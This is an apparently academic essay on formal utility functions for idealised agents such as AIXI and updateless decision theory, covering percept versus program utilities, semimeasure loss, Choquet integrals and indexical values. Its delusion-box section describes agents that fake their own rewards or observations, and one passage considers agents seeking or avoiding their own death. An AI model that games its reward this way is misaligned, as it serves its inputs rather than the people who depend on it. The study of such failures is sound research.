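A percept function can still make an agent act to help people it never sees. Suppose the room contains a lever that sends food outside with no visible effect, and the people in the first program survive only if the agent pulls it. Histories in which the agent pulls the lever have a percept utility of 0.8, and the others have 0, so the agent pulls it. The percept function is enough to predict this agent's choices, but it describes the agent's values much less well, because nobody could tell from the number 0.8 that it had anything to do with people.

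The averaging also makes the function harder to compute. Suppose *U* is lower semicomputable, or "enumerable" in Heinisch's terminology, so that a program can approximate it from below. Calculating *u* requires finding every program that fits the history. This search never ends, because a program that has produced nothing so far may still return the right percepts later. If the search finds the populated world first, the estimate is 1. It drops to 0.8 when the search finds the empty world, and other programs may raise it again. The estimates converge on the right value, but they can move up or down along the way, so *u* is approximable without being enumerable. Conversely, an enumerable *u* always gives an enumerable *U*. For this reason Heinisch tentatively recommended attaching utilities to programs.

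This matters for premise 3, that the utility function is computable. A person could have a simple, computable utility function on programs even though no program computes the equivalent function on percepts. The uncomputability would then come from the universal prior, not from the person's values. It doesn't affect the agent's planning, because the denominator that causes it cancels out of the expected utility.

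### Programs that return the same percepts

Theorists also often write AIXI with semimeasures as the hypotheses instead of deterministic programs. A semimeasure gives each possible next percept a probability, and these probabilities may add up to less than 1. The two versions make the same predictions, and Heinisch considered them practically equivalent.

Mennen objected that a semimeasure may leave out the hidden states that *U* depends on. A program determines, for example, whether a Turing machine prints zeros on a part of its tape that the agent cannot see. In the sealed room, both programs respond to the same actions with the same percepts, so they are the same semimeasure and count as one hypothesis. An agent that assigns utilities to semimeasures therefore cannot assign 1 to one world and 0 to the other. Mennen would accept semimeasures only if each one, together with the observations,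 determined everything that happens in the environment.

Even with programs, the hidden states may leave out things that exist. Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, raises this difficulty in *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*. A good model of the agent's percepts may omit the details of anything the agent doesn't perceive, just as a video game need not draw rooms the player hasn't entered. If AIXI's models work like this, they may not contain people in the places where people live.

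Skipping details can make a hypothesis look simpler. Suppose the lives of the people outside depend on 100 coin flips that never affect a percept. A program that spells out one set of results needs 100 extra bits, so its weight is smaller by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>. But there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible sets of results, and the programs for all of them together weigh about as much as one program that omits the flips. So, as Wyeth notes, skipping details shouldn't matter when all the models are considered together. The agent's confidence that there are people outside would still depend on whether it takes more instructions to simulate them or to leave them out, and its observations could not correct a mistake.

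### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied agents that can control their own inputs. They split the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box", which every observation passes through before reaching the agent. The box runs a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. At first this program passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs any observations the agent chooses.

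A reward-maximising agent programs the box to show the highest possible reward, which is 1, at every step. The agent does not have to be sure that the box exists. Let *P* be its probability for the box, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Trying the box is worth at least *P*. Not trying it is worth at most *P* *r̄* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would get perfect rewards in every world without a box. The first value is larger when

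$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an average reward of 0.5, the agent uses the box once its probability exceeds two-thirds, if not sooner.

An agent that pursues a goal instead of rewards still has a reason to use the box. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a utility function on its observations, and the value of reaching its goal halves with each step of delay. Suppose it needs ten steps to reach the goal in the inner environment, but only three to get observations from the box that count as success. It then uses the box once it thinks the chance that the box exists is above 2<sup>3−10</sup>, or 1 in 128. A third agent, which tries to predict its own inputs correctly, uses the box to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict.

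Ring and Orseau compare the reward-maximiser to a drug user who can still reason and observe the world, because it only has to falsify the reward. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their observations, which makes them blind. A fourth agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, does not rely on the box, because it learns nothing about the inner environment from inputs it has invented. Ring and Orseau conclude that such a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence. But it is a poor model of human values, because people want much more from the world than information about it.

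Heinisch argued that an agent with a well-specified utility function would not build a delusion box. The proof concerns an action that the agent can take only at its last step, and that builds a box in some environments and does something else in others. The equivalence result allows the designers to attach utilities to programs, so they assign a utility of 0, the lowest possible, whenever the action builds a box. The agent then takes the action only if it does enough good in the other environments to be worthwhile.

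The argument is valid, but it assumes that the designers have already identified every program in which the action builds a box. Heinisch acknowledged in the exchange with Mennen that this was the hard part of the problem. Heinisch also described how a hand-written utility function could go wrong. Designers might assign high values to the sights and actions involved in rescuing a princess, without foreseeing that the agent could produce them far more easily by playing *Super Mario*.

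A utility function that depends on hidden states does not need a list of delusion boxes. Suppose an agent looks after the grain store in the village from the first section and can see it only through a camera. It can repair the roof, which saves six units of grain, or put a picture of a full store in front of the lens and let the grain rot. A function that counts the grain on camera gives 6 in both cases. One that counts the grain in the program's hidden state gives 6 for the repair and 0 for the picture, so the agent repairs the roof. However, this function needs a way to recognise grain in every program, which is premise 5.

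By the equivalence result, some percept function also makes the agent repair the roof. It gives a low value to the history in which the agent puts up a picture and then sees a full store, because the store is empty in most of the programs that fit that history. The delusion box is therefore a danger for agents that value certain percepts for their own sake, but not for agents whose utility functions use percepts as evidence about something else. People usually treat their own experiences as evidence too. Parents who pay for a child's medicine want the child to recover, and a reassuring false report would not satisfy them.

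### General utility functions

The 2012 proposals left several mathematical questions open, especially for agents that live forever. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) define a version of AIXI that can use any continuous utility function on percept histories, including histories that end after finitely many steps. They prove that this agent always has a best policy. Without continuity, there may be no best policy, because each policy may be slightly worse than another that waits longer before acting.

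Wyeth and Hutter say that their framework includes the earlier proposals as special cases. This is true of Mennen's proposal when lives are finite, but it needs a qualification when they are infinite. Suppose one program shows the agent a green light forever, whatever the agent does, and has a utility of 1, while all other programs have a utility of 0. Mennen's version requires continuity only in the agent's actions within each program, and a constant utility satisfies that. After averaging over programs, the history in which the light stays green forever has a percept utility at least as large as the green-light program's weight. Any history in which a red light eventually appears has a utility of 0, no matter how late it appears. The percept utility function is therefore discontinuous, and Wyeth and Hutter's theorem doesn't apply to it.

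Their theory does not specify a particular utility function. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth hopes to narrow down which functions are reasonable, but doubts that it is easy to write one that is both safe and useful.

### When a hypothesis stops predicting

Some of AIXI's hypotheses return percepts for a while and then produce nothing more, either because the program halts or because it goes on calculating forever without output. No program can identify all such hypotheses in advance, since that would solve the halting problem. They have to stay in the mixture, and as a result its probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1. The missing amount is the semimeasure loss:

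$$L(h,a)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid h,a)$$

Here ν is the agent's belief distribution, *h* is the history so far, and *a* is the next action. Suppose the next percept is either a green light or a red one. Hypotheses with half the total weight predict green, and hypotheses with a quarter of the weight predict red. The remaining quarter belongs to hypotheses that predict nothing, so the loss is 0.25.

An agent with a general utility function has to treat the missing quarter somehow. Let a green light be worth 1 and a red light 0.2. The hypotheses that make predictions contribute 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.55, and the total depends on what the agent assumes about the rest:

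| Treatment of the missing probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| The agent dies, and death is worth 0 | 0.55 |
| The worst possible percept occurs | 0.60 |
| The other hypotheses share it in proportion | 0.73 |

### Missing probability as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the semimeasure loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. The agent chooses each action in response to the last percept, so if no percept arrives, it can never act again. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly like entering a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0.

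The value of death therefore depends on where the designers put the zero of the reward scale. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its true environment. If all its rewards lie between 0 and 1, it avoids certain death whenever it can expect any reward by staying alive. If they are all negative, it seeks death, because 0 is the best total it can get. Adding a constant to an ordinary utility function doesn't change behaviour, but adding one to these rewards can, because the implicit value of death stays at 0. Designers can avoid the problem by stating the value of death explicitly and shifting it along with the rewards.

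Each time AIXI survives a risk, it gives more weight to hypotheses in which there was no risk. Only observing its own death could correct this, and it cannot observe that. Its estimated chance of dying on the path it follows therefore tends to zero, even if the real danger stays the same. It may still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

Wyeth thinks the death interpretation fails for two reasons. First, histories tend to break off after beginnings that a short program can describe, and many of these beginnings have nothing to do with the destruction of a machine. Second, AIXI could expect its hardware to be destroyed without expecting its percepts to end. It might predict endless black images, or continued observations that its actions no longer affect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the underlying assumption, common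 in reinforcement learning theory, that an agent is separate from its environment. AIXI's hypotheses need not represent the machine that runs it, so they need not connect damage to that machine with the end of its percepts.

Human values can also concern events after a person's death, as they do for someone who writes a will. Suppose two worlds give Ana the same experiences until she dies, but the village then thrives in one and starves in the other. A function on percept histories has to give the history that ends at her death a single number that averages over both worlds, just as 0.8 did for the sealed room. A function on execution histories can give the two worlds different values.

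### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. A hypothesis that stops producing output has failed to predict what comes next, but the world may not have ended. On this view, ν stands for a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. This set, called a credal set, contains every distribution that gives each event at least the probability ν gives it. In the example, the chance of a green light could be anything from 0.5 to 0.75.

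An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for evaluating its options. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s. For a non-negative utility function *u* it is

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db=\min_{p}\int u\,dp$$

In the middle expression, ν(*u* ≥ *b*) is the probability that the utility is at least *b*. On the right, *p* ranges over the credal set. In the example, the utility is certain to be at least 0.2, and it exceeds each level between 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.5. The integral is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which matches the worst case in the table. One can picture an opponent who decides where the missing probability goes but can move it only among continuations of the history at which it went missing.

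The two interpretations agree if rewards are never negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards, because the worst continuation then gives only zero rewards. Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows how they can differ. At each step the agent chooses action 1, which gives a reward of 1, or action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at step *t* is multiplied by 2<sup>−*t*</sup>.

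Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. On the death interpretation, the chance that an agent that always chooses action 2 still receives its reward at step *t* is 2<sup>−*t*</sup>. Its policy is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty 2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=\frac{2}{3}$$

so the safe policy is better. Wyeth and Hutter observe that the Choquet integral gives the risky policy a higher value than this, because 0 is not a possible reward in this environment. The lowest reward is 1, so even in the worst case the agent gets 1 at every step, which adds up to 1. It gets one more at each step for which the interaction lasts, and these extras add up to 1/3. The total is 4/3, and the risky policy is now better.

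Subtracting 3 from every reward changes the rewards to −2 and −1. This only moves the zero, but it reverses the ranking under the death interpretation, where the safe policy is now worth −2 and the risky one −1/3. With the Choquet integral the values become −2 and −5/3, so the risky policy is still better. The choice of zero therefore doesn't matter under the Choquet integral's worst-case rule, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but it matters under the death interpretation unless death has an explicit utility of its own.

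However, ignorance alone does not justify expecting the worst. Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason for pessimism, although there may be a technical one. If a program can calculate which percepts lead to the lowest utilities, there is a short program that behaves normally up to some simple point in the history and then produces those percepts. The universal prior gives that program substantial weight. But the same argument supports optimism when a program can calculate the best percepts.

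The third row of the table is Solomonoff normalisation, which gives the missing probability to the hypotheses that still make predictions. It clearly helps in one case, where an opponent controls part of a sequence and the rest follows a rule. The normalised universal prior can then learn to predict certain bits that follow the rule, while the original prior fails. This suggests that, for prediction at least, it is a mistake to always treat a hypothesis that stops making predictions as saying that the world ends.

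### How hard the values are to calculate

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the worst-case value of a policy is lower semicomputable if the utility function is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable, and the distribution of histories under that policy is lower semicomputable. The value of the best policy in such an environment is also lower semicomputable.

On the death interpretation this can fail. Suppose every reward is negative and death is worth 0. If a hypothesis has produced no new percept for a million computation steps, it looks like death, which raises the estimated value of the policy. If the hypothesis then produces another percept with a negative reward, the estimate has to come down. The probability that a history has ended is the difference between two quantities that a program can only approach from below, so estimates of it can rise or fall. The worst-case rule avoids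 this by starting from the lowest utility that any continuation could have and raising the estimate as more percepts appear.

Neither interpretation makes AIXI computable. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter constructed a limit-computable version with an infinite horizon that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward. Limit-computable means that a program can produce a series of guesses about which action to take, and the guesses eventually stop changing, but the program never indicates which guess is final. Leike and Hutter's method needs only limit-computable values, so replacing them with lower semicomputable ones does not directly improve the result.

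## Valuing many programs at once

AIXI drops a program from consideration as soon as a percept contradicts it, but an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) always keeps its whole list of programs. For each policy, it considers how all of them would run if it followed that policy. Its utility function takes many execution histories at once, so it can express some values that a function on single histories cannot.

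### Dai's formalism

*Towards a New Decision Theory* describes an agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output Y. The world programs P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub> and so on use S as a subroutine. If S returns Y instead of Z, every program that calls S on X runs differently from then on. So does every program that calls a subroutine that always gives the same answers as S, such as the agent rewritten in another programming language. The agent picks the output that makes all these programs run in the way it prefers.

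Usually the agent can't work out exactly how a program would run. Dai therefore gave it a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, and left open how such a thing would work. In the notation of McAllister, a policy *f* has the expected utility

$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

Here *E* is a list of execution histories (*E*<sub>1</sub>, *E*<sub>2</sub>, …), one for each program. *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability, according to the agent's mathematical intuition, that every program runs as the list describes if the agent follows *f*. *U* assigns a single number to the whole list.

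The 2009 version chose an output for each input separately. Dai later changed it to choose the whole policy at once and named the result UDT1.1. Suppose two copies of an agent see different room numbers. One must guard the grain and the other the well, but it doesn't matter which copy does which job. If the agent considers one room number at a time, it can't tell which job the other copy will take, so both may end up guarding the grain. An agent that compares whole policies picks one that gives each room number a different job.

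Dai's main example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent starts with $100 and cares equally about the two runs. If its policy is to pay, it ends with $0 in the heads run and $10,100 in the tails run, an average of $5,050. If its policy is to refuse, it has $100 in both. It therefore pays, even after it has seen heads and knows that it will get nothing back in this run.

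### When the preferences split into weights and utilities

In that example the agent values each run separately and adds up the results. Its utility function has the form

$$U(E_1,E_2,\dots)=w_1u_1(E_1)+w_2u_2(E_2)+\dots$$

where *w*<sub>1</sub> is the weight of the first program and *u*<sub>1</sub> is the utility of its run. These weights are separate from the probabilities in *M*, which concern how a given program would run.

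Dai discussed the condition for such a split, a form of the independence axiom, in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009). If someone prefers A to B in one world when C happens in another, they must still prefer A to B when D happens in the other world instead. A commenter objected that whether you want a Nintendo or a PlayStation depends on which games you have. Dai replied that this is not a counterexample, because the console and the games are in the same world, and a utility function on a single world can value combinations. A real counterexample would be someone who wants an apple in the heads world only if the tails world contains an orange.

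The preference for drawing lots between Ana and Ben can take this form too. A person may prefer that Ana eats in one world and Ben in the other, rather than Ana in both. A utility function on lists of histories can represent this preference without counting the draw as part of the outcome.

Suppose the villagers have a song, and someone wants it to survive in at least one of two worlds but doesn't care which, or whether it survives in both.

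| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| The song dies out in both worlds | 0 |
| It survives only in world 1 | 1 |
| It survives only in world 2 | 1 |
| It survives in both worlds | 1 |

If this were a weighted sum, saving the song in world 1 would add 1 and saving it in world 2 would add another 1, so saving it in both would give 2. The table has 1 there, so no weights and utilities can reproduce it.

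This affects what the person chooses. Suppose a safe policy saves the song in world 1 and loses it in world 2. A risky policy saves it in both worlds if some distant digit of π is even and loses it in both if the digit is odd, and the person thinks each is equally likely. A weighted sum with equal weights rates the two policies the same, because each saves the song in half the worlds on average, but the person in the table gives the safe policy 1 and the risky one 0.5.

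Dai's condition is not quite strong enough to guarantee the split when an agent is uncertain about mathematics. Someone might assign a value of 1 if the song dies out everywhere, 2 if it survives in one world and 4 if it survives in both. This person prefers survival in each world, whatever happens in the other, so the condition holds. But the safe policy is worth 2 and the risky one is worth (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5, while a weighted sum that treats the worlds alike would rate them equally. The split requires a person to care only about the chance of each history within each program, and not about whether good outcomes in different programs occur together.

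Dai thought that human preferences satisfy independence at least approximately, and found this puzzling. They may do so partly because people usually assume only one world is real. On that assumption, it makes little sense to be content that the song survives in "at least one" world, since that world may not exist. If all the worlds are real, wanting the song to survive in at least one of them is like wanting a species to survive on at least one island, which many people would understand.

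### Weights as degrees of caring

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considered what the weights mean. They could be beliefs about which world is the only real one or, if all worlds are real, about which one the agent is in. They could also measure how real each world is, or how much the agent cares about it. Dai leaned towards the last view, because any weights an agent has before observing anything look arbitrary, and people tolerate arbitrariness more easily in values than in beliefs.

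If the weights measure caring, only the product of weight and utility matters. For example, one agent might give world 1 a weight of 0.8 and world 2 a weight of 0.2, and assign a thriving village a utility of 10 in either, so the products are 8 and 2. Another agent might give both worlds a weight of 0.5 but assign a thriving village 16 in world 1 and 4 in world 2. Its products are also 8 and 2. If their other products match as well, the two agents always make the same choices, even though the first seems to find world 2 unlikely and the second seems to care less about it.

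Separating beliefs from values requires assuming that something is equally valuable in every world. Money is the usual choice, but Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, points out that it fails for questions such as whether there will be hyperinflation, because ten dollars buys very little if there is. Matolcsi prefers to imagine bets whose prize is a happy planet far away. This works for everyday questions but not for the question of how many alien civilisations exist, since one more happy planet may matter less in a universe already full of life.

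The line between beliefs and values matters in practice, because people usually think that beliefs can be wrong and that values deserve respect. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal for an AI that would work out what people would want if, among other things, it replaced their false beliefs with true ones. If a person's preferences fix only the products, there is more than one way to decide which part to correct.

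A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked why, on this view, people shouldn't care only about the worlds where everything turns out well. Dai answered that people can't choose their weights, any more than they can improve their lives by assigning infinite utility to everything. Someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real would probably not spend their savings on lottery tickets, because they would still care about the many worlds in which the tickets lose.

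An agent with fixed weights can also learn. *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives another example, in which an agent watches someone draw balls from an urn that holds five red and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it is scored on its accuracy. The balls could come out in 10! (about 3.6 million) orders, and the agent cares about all of them equally. Its best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, so after a red first ball it answers 4/9. Someone who updated their beliefs by Bayes's rule would give the same answer. The UDT agent gives it without changing any weights, because its answer after seeing a red first ball affects only the orders that start with red.

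### Caring in proportion to simplicity

A familiar argument for taking the weights from the universal prior is that simple hypotheses have a good record of prediction. That record is relevant if the weights are beliefs, but not if they measure caring. Vanessa Kosoy's *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015) nevertheless uses the universal prior in a UDT setting. It encodes each universe as an infinite string of 0s and 1s and averages a utility function over all the strings, weighted by the prior.

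Dai objected in the comments that, in a universe that lasts forever, these weights favour moments that are easy to specify. A moment an enormous round number of seconds after the beginning would matter far more than an ordinary moment of about the same age, and Dai saw no reason to care about it more. The universal prior might only limit how much a person can care about each world, since the person's mind is finite.

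A mathematical bound supports Dai's suggestion. If a program of *k* bits computes a person's weights, each weight is at most roughly 2<sup>*k*</sup> times the weight the universal prior gives the same world. A person with a simple set of weights therefore can't care much about a very complex world. But they can care much less about a simple world than the prior would suggest, or not at all.

Kosoy defended the prior by arguing that there has to be some penalty for places that are hard to locate. Otherwise "Boltzmann brains", which form briefly by chance out of random matter, would dominate the total in a large enough universe. Dai agreed but asked why it should be this penalty. Kosoy then suggested picturing reality as a universal machine that runs on random bits and outputs universes. Simple universes, and parts of universes that are easy to locate, come up more often. One could then care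 about every instance equally, and the simple ones would matter more because there are more of them. Dai replied that this would make more sense if reality were really like that, but asked how anyone could know, and which universal machine it would be.

Kosoy's fallback was that only the product of prior and utility is meaningful, so a person who disagrees with the prior can put the difference into the utility function. This works only up to a point, because Kosoy's utility functions are bounded (they never exceed some fixed number) and can't make up for weights that shrink without limit. The argument about Boltzmann brains is a good reason to discount some places, and infinitely many worlds can't all have the same positive weight if the total is finite, but neither point is a reason to choose a discount of exactly one half per bit.

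### How much the programming language matters

The length of a program depends on the language. If a *c*-bit interpreter lets language A run any program written in language B, a world's shortest program in A is at most about *c* bits longer than its shortest program in B. Changing the language can therefore change a world's weight by a factor of up to about 2<sup>*c*</sup>. For a 100-bit interpreter, that limit is about 10<sup>30</sup>. Someone who cares a trillion times more about world 1 than about world 2 under one language might care more about world 2 under another.

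In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi gives the example of a language in which "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing next door" is a very short program. A person whose prior came from that language could think there is a 50% chance of meeting Bigfoot in the next room. Matolcsi wants to be able to tell this person that they are wrong, but the universal prior alone doesn't provide an argument for saying so.

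In prediction, evidence eventually corrects this, since the person can open the door. In the comments on *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, Kosoy argued that such differences become negligible for agents with a lot of evidence. A commenter replied that this holds for prediction, where a difference of *K* bits between languages leads to at most *K* errors. Evidence provides no similar correction when the same factor applies to how much an agent cares about a world, because no observation can show that the agent cares too much.

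Kosoy's argument holds when the worlds give the agent different observations, because the evidence then shows which of them its choice affects. Evidence doesn't help when several worlds contain the agent with the same observations, like the two worlds that fit everything an agent in a sealed room can see. The agent's choice affects all of these worlds, and they keep their initial relative weights. The commenter also argued that a small change in the encoding of universes could make the agent take almost any simple but silly action. Kosoy accepted that the encoding matters, and compared its effect to choosing a different universal machine.

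By 2023 Kosoy held, in comments on Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, that no universal machine is uniquely correct. Agents tend to do well in the kinds of worlds their priors favour, and no prior is best in every world. In practice Kosoy would learn a person's own prior, starting from some natural measure of description length, and expected reasonable measures to give similar results. Dai had said that a subjective or arbitrary choice of prior would be "pretty unsatisfying".

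The dependence on language is less of a problem for the claim that human values fit this form than for a theory of rational belief, because people's values differ and so their weights can too. But anyone trying to state a person's values would also have to find out how much that person cares about each possible world, and few people have ever considered the question.

### Two programs with the same history

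A second program for the village in the first section stores the sum and difference of Ana's and Ben's welfare and goes through the same events. It isn't obvious whether a UDT agent should count their lives once or twice. Suppose one policy helps this village in both programs, and another policy helps a different village in a third program. All three programs have equal weight. Helping the first village is worth 1 in each program, and helping the other is worth 1.5. If the agent counts every program, the first policy wins by 2 to 1.5. If it counts each distinct history once, the second policy wins by 1.5 to 1.

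Dai's format permits both answers, because *U* takes the whole list as input and can ignore a history that has already appeared. However, if an agent ignores duplicates, how much it values one program's run depends on whether another program contains the same events, so its utility function no longer splits into weights and utilities. The agent could restore the split by merging duplicates before assigning weights. But no program can determine in general whether two programs behave the same way forever, so the agent could not always tell which ones to merge.

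The universal prior adds up the weights of all the programs that produce an output. If an output has one program of 20 bits and another of 22 bits, the second adds a quarter as much weight as the first. In the 1970s Leonid Levin proved that the total weight of an output's programs is at most a fixed multiple of the shortest program's weight. For an agent that cares in proportion to simplicity, counting duplicates therefore makes a limited difference, much as changing the programming language does.

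Experiences can also repeat within a single run, and Matolcsi uses the Sleeping Beauty problem to show that this affects what look like probabilities. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one with probability *p*, decided by a random number generator. The value of *p* at which she is indifferent looks like her probability for heads.

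If two identical chocolates that she forgets are worth twice as much as one, she is indifferent at *p* = 1/3. If the second adds nothing, she cares only about the chance of having the experience at least once. Betting on heads gives her a chance of 1/2, so she is indifferent when

$$\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\left(1-(1-p)^2\right)=\tfrac12$$

which gives a *p* of about 0.382. Views in between give numbers in between. Beauty knows everything about the experiment in each case, and the numbers differ only because of how she values a repeated experience.

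### Copies and the word "me"

A program describes a world from the outside, while many human wishes are about the person who has them. Suppose a program copies Ana in her sleep and puts the copies in two identical rooms. Both wake up with the same memories and see the same two buttons. Since they are identical, they press the same one, and bread arrives as follows:

| | Loaves in room 1 | Loaves in room 2 |
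|---|---|---|
| Both press left | 3 | 0 |
| Both press right | 1 | 1 |

Ana wants bread for herself. The execution history contains both rooms, and nothing in it marks either copy as "me". If "me" is the copy in room 1, left is better by 3 loaves to 1. If it is the copy in room 2, right is better by 1 to 0. If it is both copies, left is better by 3 to 2. A utility function can include an instruction to count the loaves in room 1, but neither copy could supply that instruction, because neither knows which room she is in.

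In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Dai asked how selfishness could work. A commenter there compared the self to a file offset, a stored number that marks where some data begin on a computer's disk. On another computer with different files, the same number points to different data. Likewise, the copies have the same thought about themselves, but it refers to a different person in each room.

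Dai described three ways to build a selfish agent. Its utility function could depend on its own perceptions, like AIXI's. It could have a fixed utility function on worlds that includes a detailed description of the agent, which is how a selfish UDT agent would work. Or it could start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. The second design doesn't fit people, because they aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. The other two fit people but produce agents that come into conflict with their earlier selves.

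In Dai's example of the conflict, someone is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, an egoist wants that copy to choose the two units, since either copy could be their future self. Afterwards, the copy that chooses takes the one unit. The original therefore has a reason to change their values before being copied. Such an agent also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging once it has seen heads, though before the flip it would have wanted to be an agent that pays.

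Indexical values are values that depend on who or where one is. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists them among the major unsolved problems. They aren't reflectively consistent, which means that an agent with such values would want to replace them. UDT excludes them by assumption, because its utility function takes only execution histories as input, but people do seem to have them. A UDT agent can still favour the copy in room 1, but it has to do so from the start and can't begin to when it discovers that it is in room 1.

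Kosoy replied that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, so a person who fails to is being irrational. Kosoy compared this failure to hyperbolic discounting, in which someone plans to save money next year and then spends it when the time comes. In both cases a person's selves disagree, and rational selves should be able to negotiate an agreement.

This is a good argument about what a rational agent would become, but it is weaker as an account of what people value now. Even the outcome of the negotiation is unclear. *Where do selfish values come from?* points out that an agent could freeze its present selfish values, but a person might instead decide that becoming selfish was a mistake and return to their earlier values. Returning to the values they had before their first observation would remove the selfishness altogether. Dai did not know which was right,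 or whether people should keep their inconsistent values.

One can also represent indexical values by changing what counts as an outcome. Philosophers use the term "centred world" for a world with a marked place in it. Ana's wish then becomes a single utility function, the number of loaves at the marked place, and both copies can share it. But premise 2 has to be amended, because an outcome is now a run of a program plus a location.

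The locations need weights too. If Ana gives each room a weight of one half, left is worth 1.5 loaves and right is worth 1. Matolcsi notes that the shortest program for one person's observations would contain the laws of nature and a pointer to that person's location in the universe, so the universal prior favours locations that are easy to specify. If the pointer to room 2 is two bits shorter than the one to room 1, room 2 has four times the weight. Left is then worth 0.6 loaves, so Ana should press right.

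### What the format leaves open

Dai later told Vladimir Nesov that an ordering of lists of execution histories seems general enough to represent any conceivable preference, except preferences about uncomputable universes, but rather useless for working out how to merge different people's preferences. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a utility function on the same lists. Multiplying Ana's utilities by ten leaves her preferences unchanged, but makes her count ten times as much if someone adds the two functions together. Ana and Ben may also give the worlds different weights. If the weights are beliefs, sharing what they know might bring the two closer, but if the weights measure how much they care about each world, they would have to bargain.

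Nesov agreed that the format was not much help, and asked what distinguishes an agent's preference from the strategy it will follow and from its algorithm as a whole. Histories of the universe might help define what a preference means, but Nesov thought them problematic in principle because nobody will ever know the true laws of the universe with certainty. Dai did not understand the objection and replied by quoting the 2009 proposal, which covers every program the universe might be and so does not require anyone to know the true laws.

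Nesov's distinction between preference and strategy is harder to capture within the format. A function that gives 1 to every list of histories in which a person follows their actual policy, and 0 to every other list, makes that policy the best one. So behaviour alone can't show which function describes the person's values, as Mindermann and Armstrong found for reward functions.

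## Preferences about infinite histories

Suppose an agent lives forever and can press a button on any day. A history has utility 1 if the agent presses the button and 0 if it never does. Each day, the agent can reason that pressing tomorrow would be just as good, and put it off. If it reasons this way every day, it never presses and gets 0. This is the procrastination paradox, a standard test case for utility functions on infinite histories.

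### The button

If 0 stands for a day without a press and 1 for a day with one, the histories 1000…, 0100…, 0010… and so on all have a utility of 1. They agree with 0000… on longer and longer beginnings, but 0000… has a utility of 0. The function is therefore discontinuous, so no program can compute it. It is still lower semicomputable, because a program's estimate can stay at 0 until a press and then rise to 1. For the wish that the village's grain never run out, the estimate starts at 1 and can only fall, so a program can approach the value only from above.

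In the button example, pressing on any particular day is a best policy, because it gives the highest possible utility, 1. The agent never presses because it decides one day at a time and relies on its later self to press. An agent that compares whole policies avoids "never press", which has a utility of 0.

Wyeth and Hutter describe a version in which comparing policies doesn't help. A first press on day *t* is worth 1 − 1/*t*, and never pressing is worth 0. Pressing on day 2 is worth 0.5, and pressing on day 100 is worth 0.99. Waiting one more day is always better, as long as the agent eventually presses, so no policy is best.

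Uncertainty can turn the original example into this one. Suppose the button works only once and its machine needs time to charge, so a first press on day *t* succeeds with probability 1 − 1/*t*. The utility is 1 if the press succeeds and 0 otherwise. Pressing on day *t* then has expected utility 1 − 1/*t*, so again there is no best policy.

### A condition that guarantees a best policy

In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, Kosoy proposes to admit only utility functions that are upper semicontinuous. This means that if the histories *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>, … agree with *h* on longer and longer beginnings, then

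$$U(h)\ \ge\ \limsup_{n\to\infty} U(h_n)$$

The condition allows utility to jump up at the limit but never down. The button function jumps down from 1 to 0, so the condition excludes it. The grain function jumps up, because histories in which the grain runs out later and later all have utility 0, while the history in which it lasts forever has utility 1. The condition allows it, along with every continuous function.

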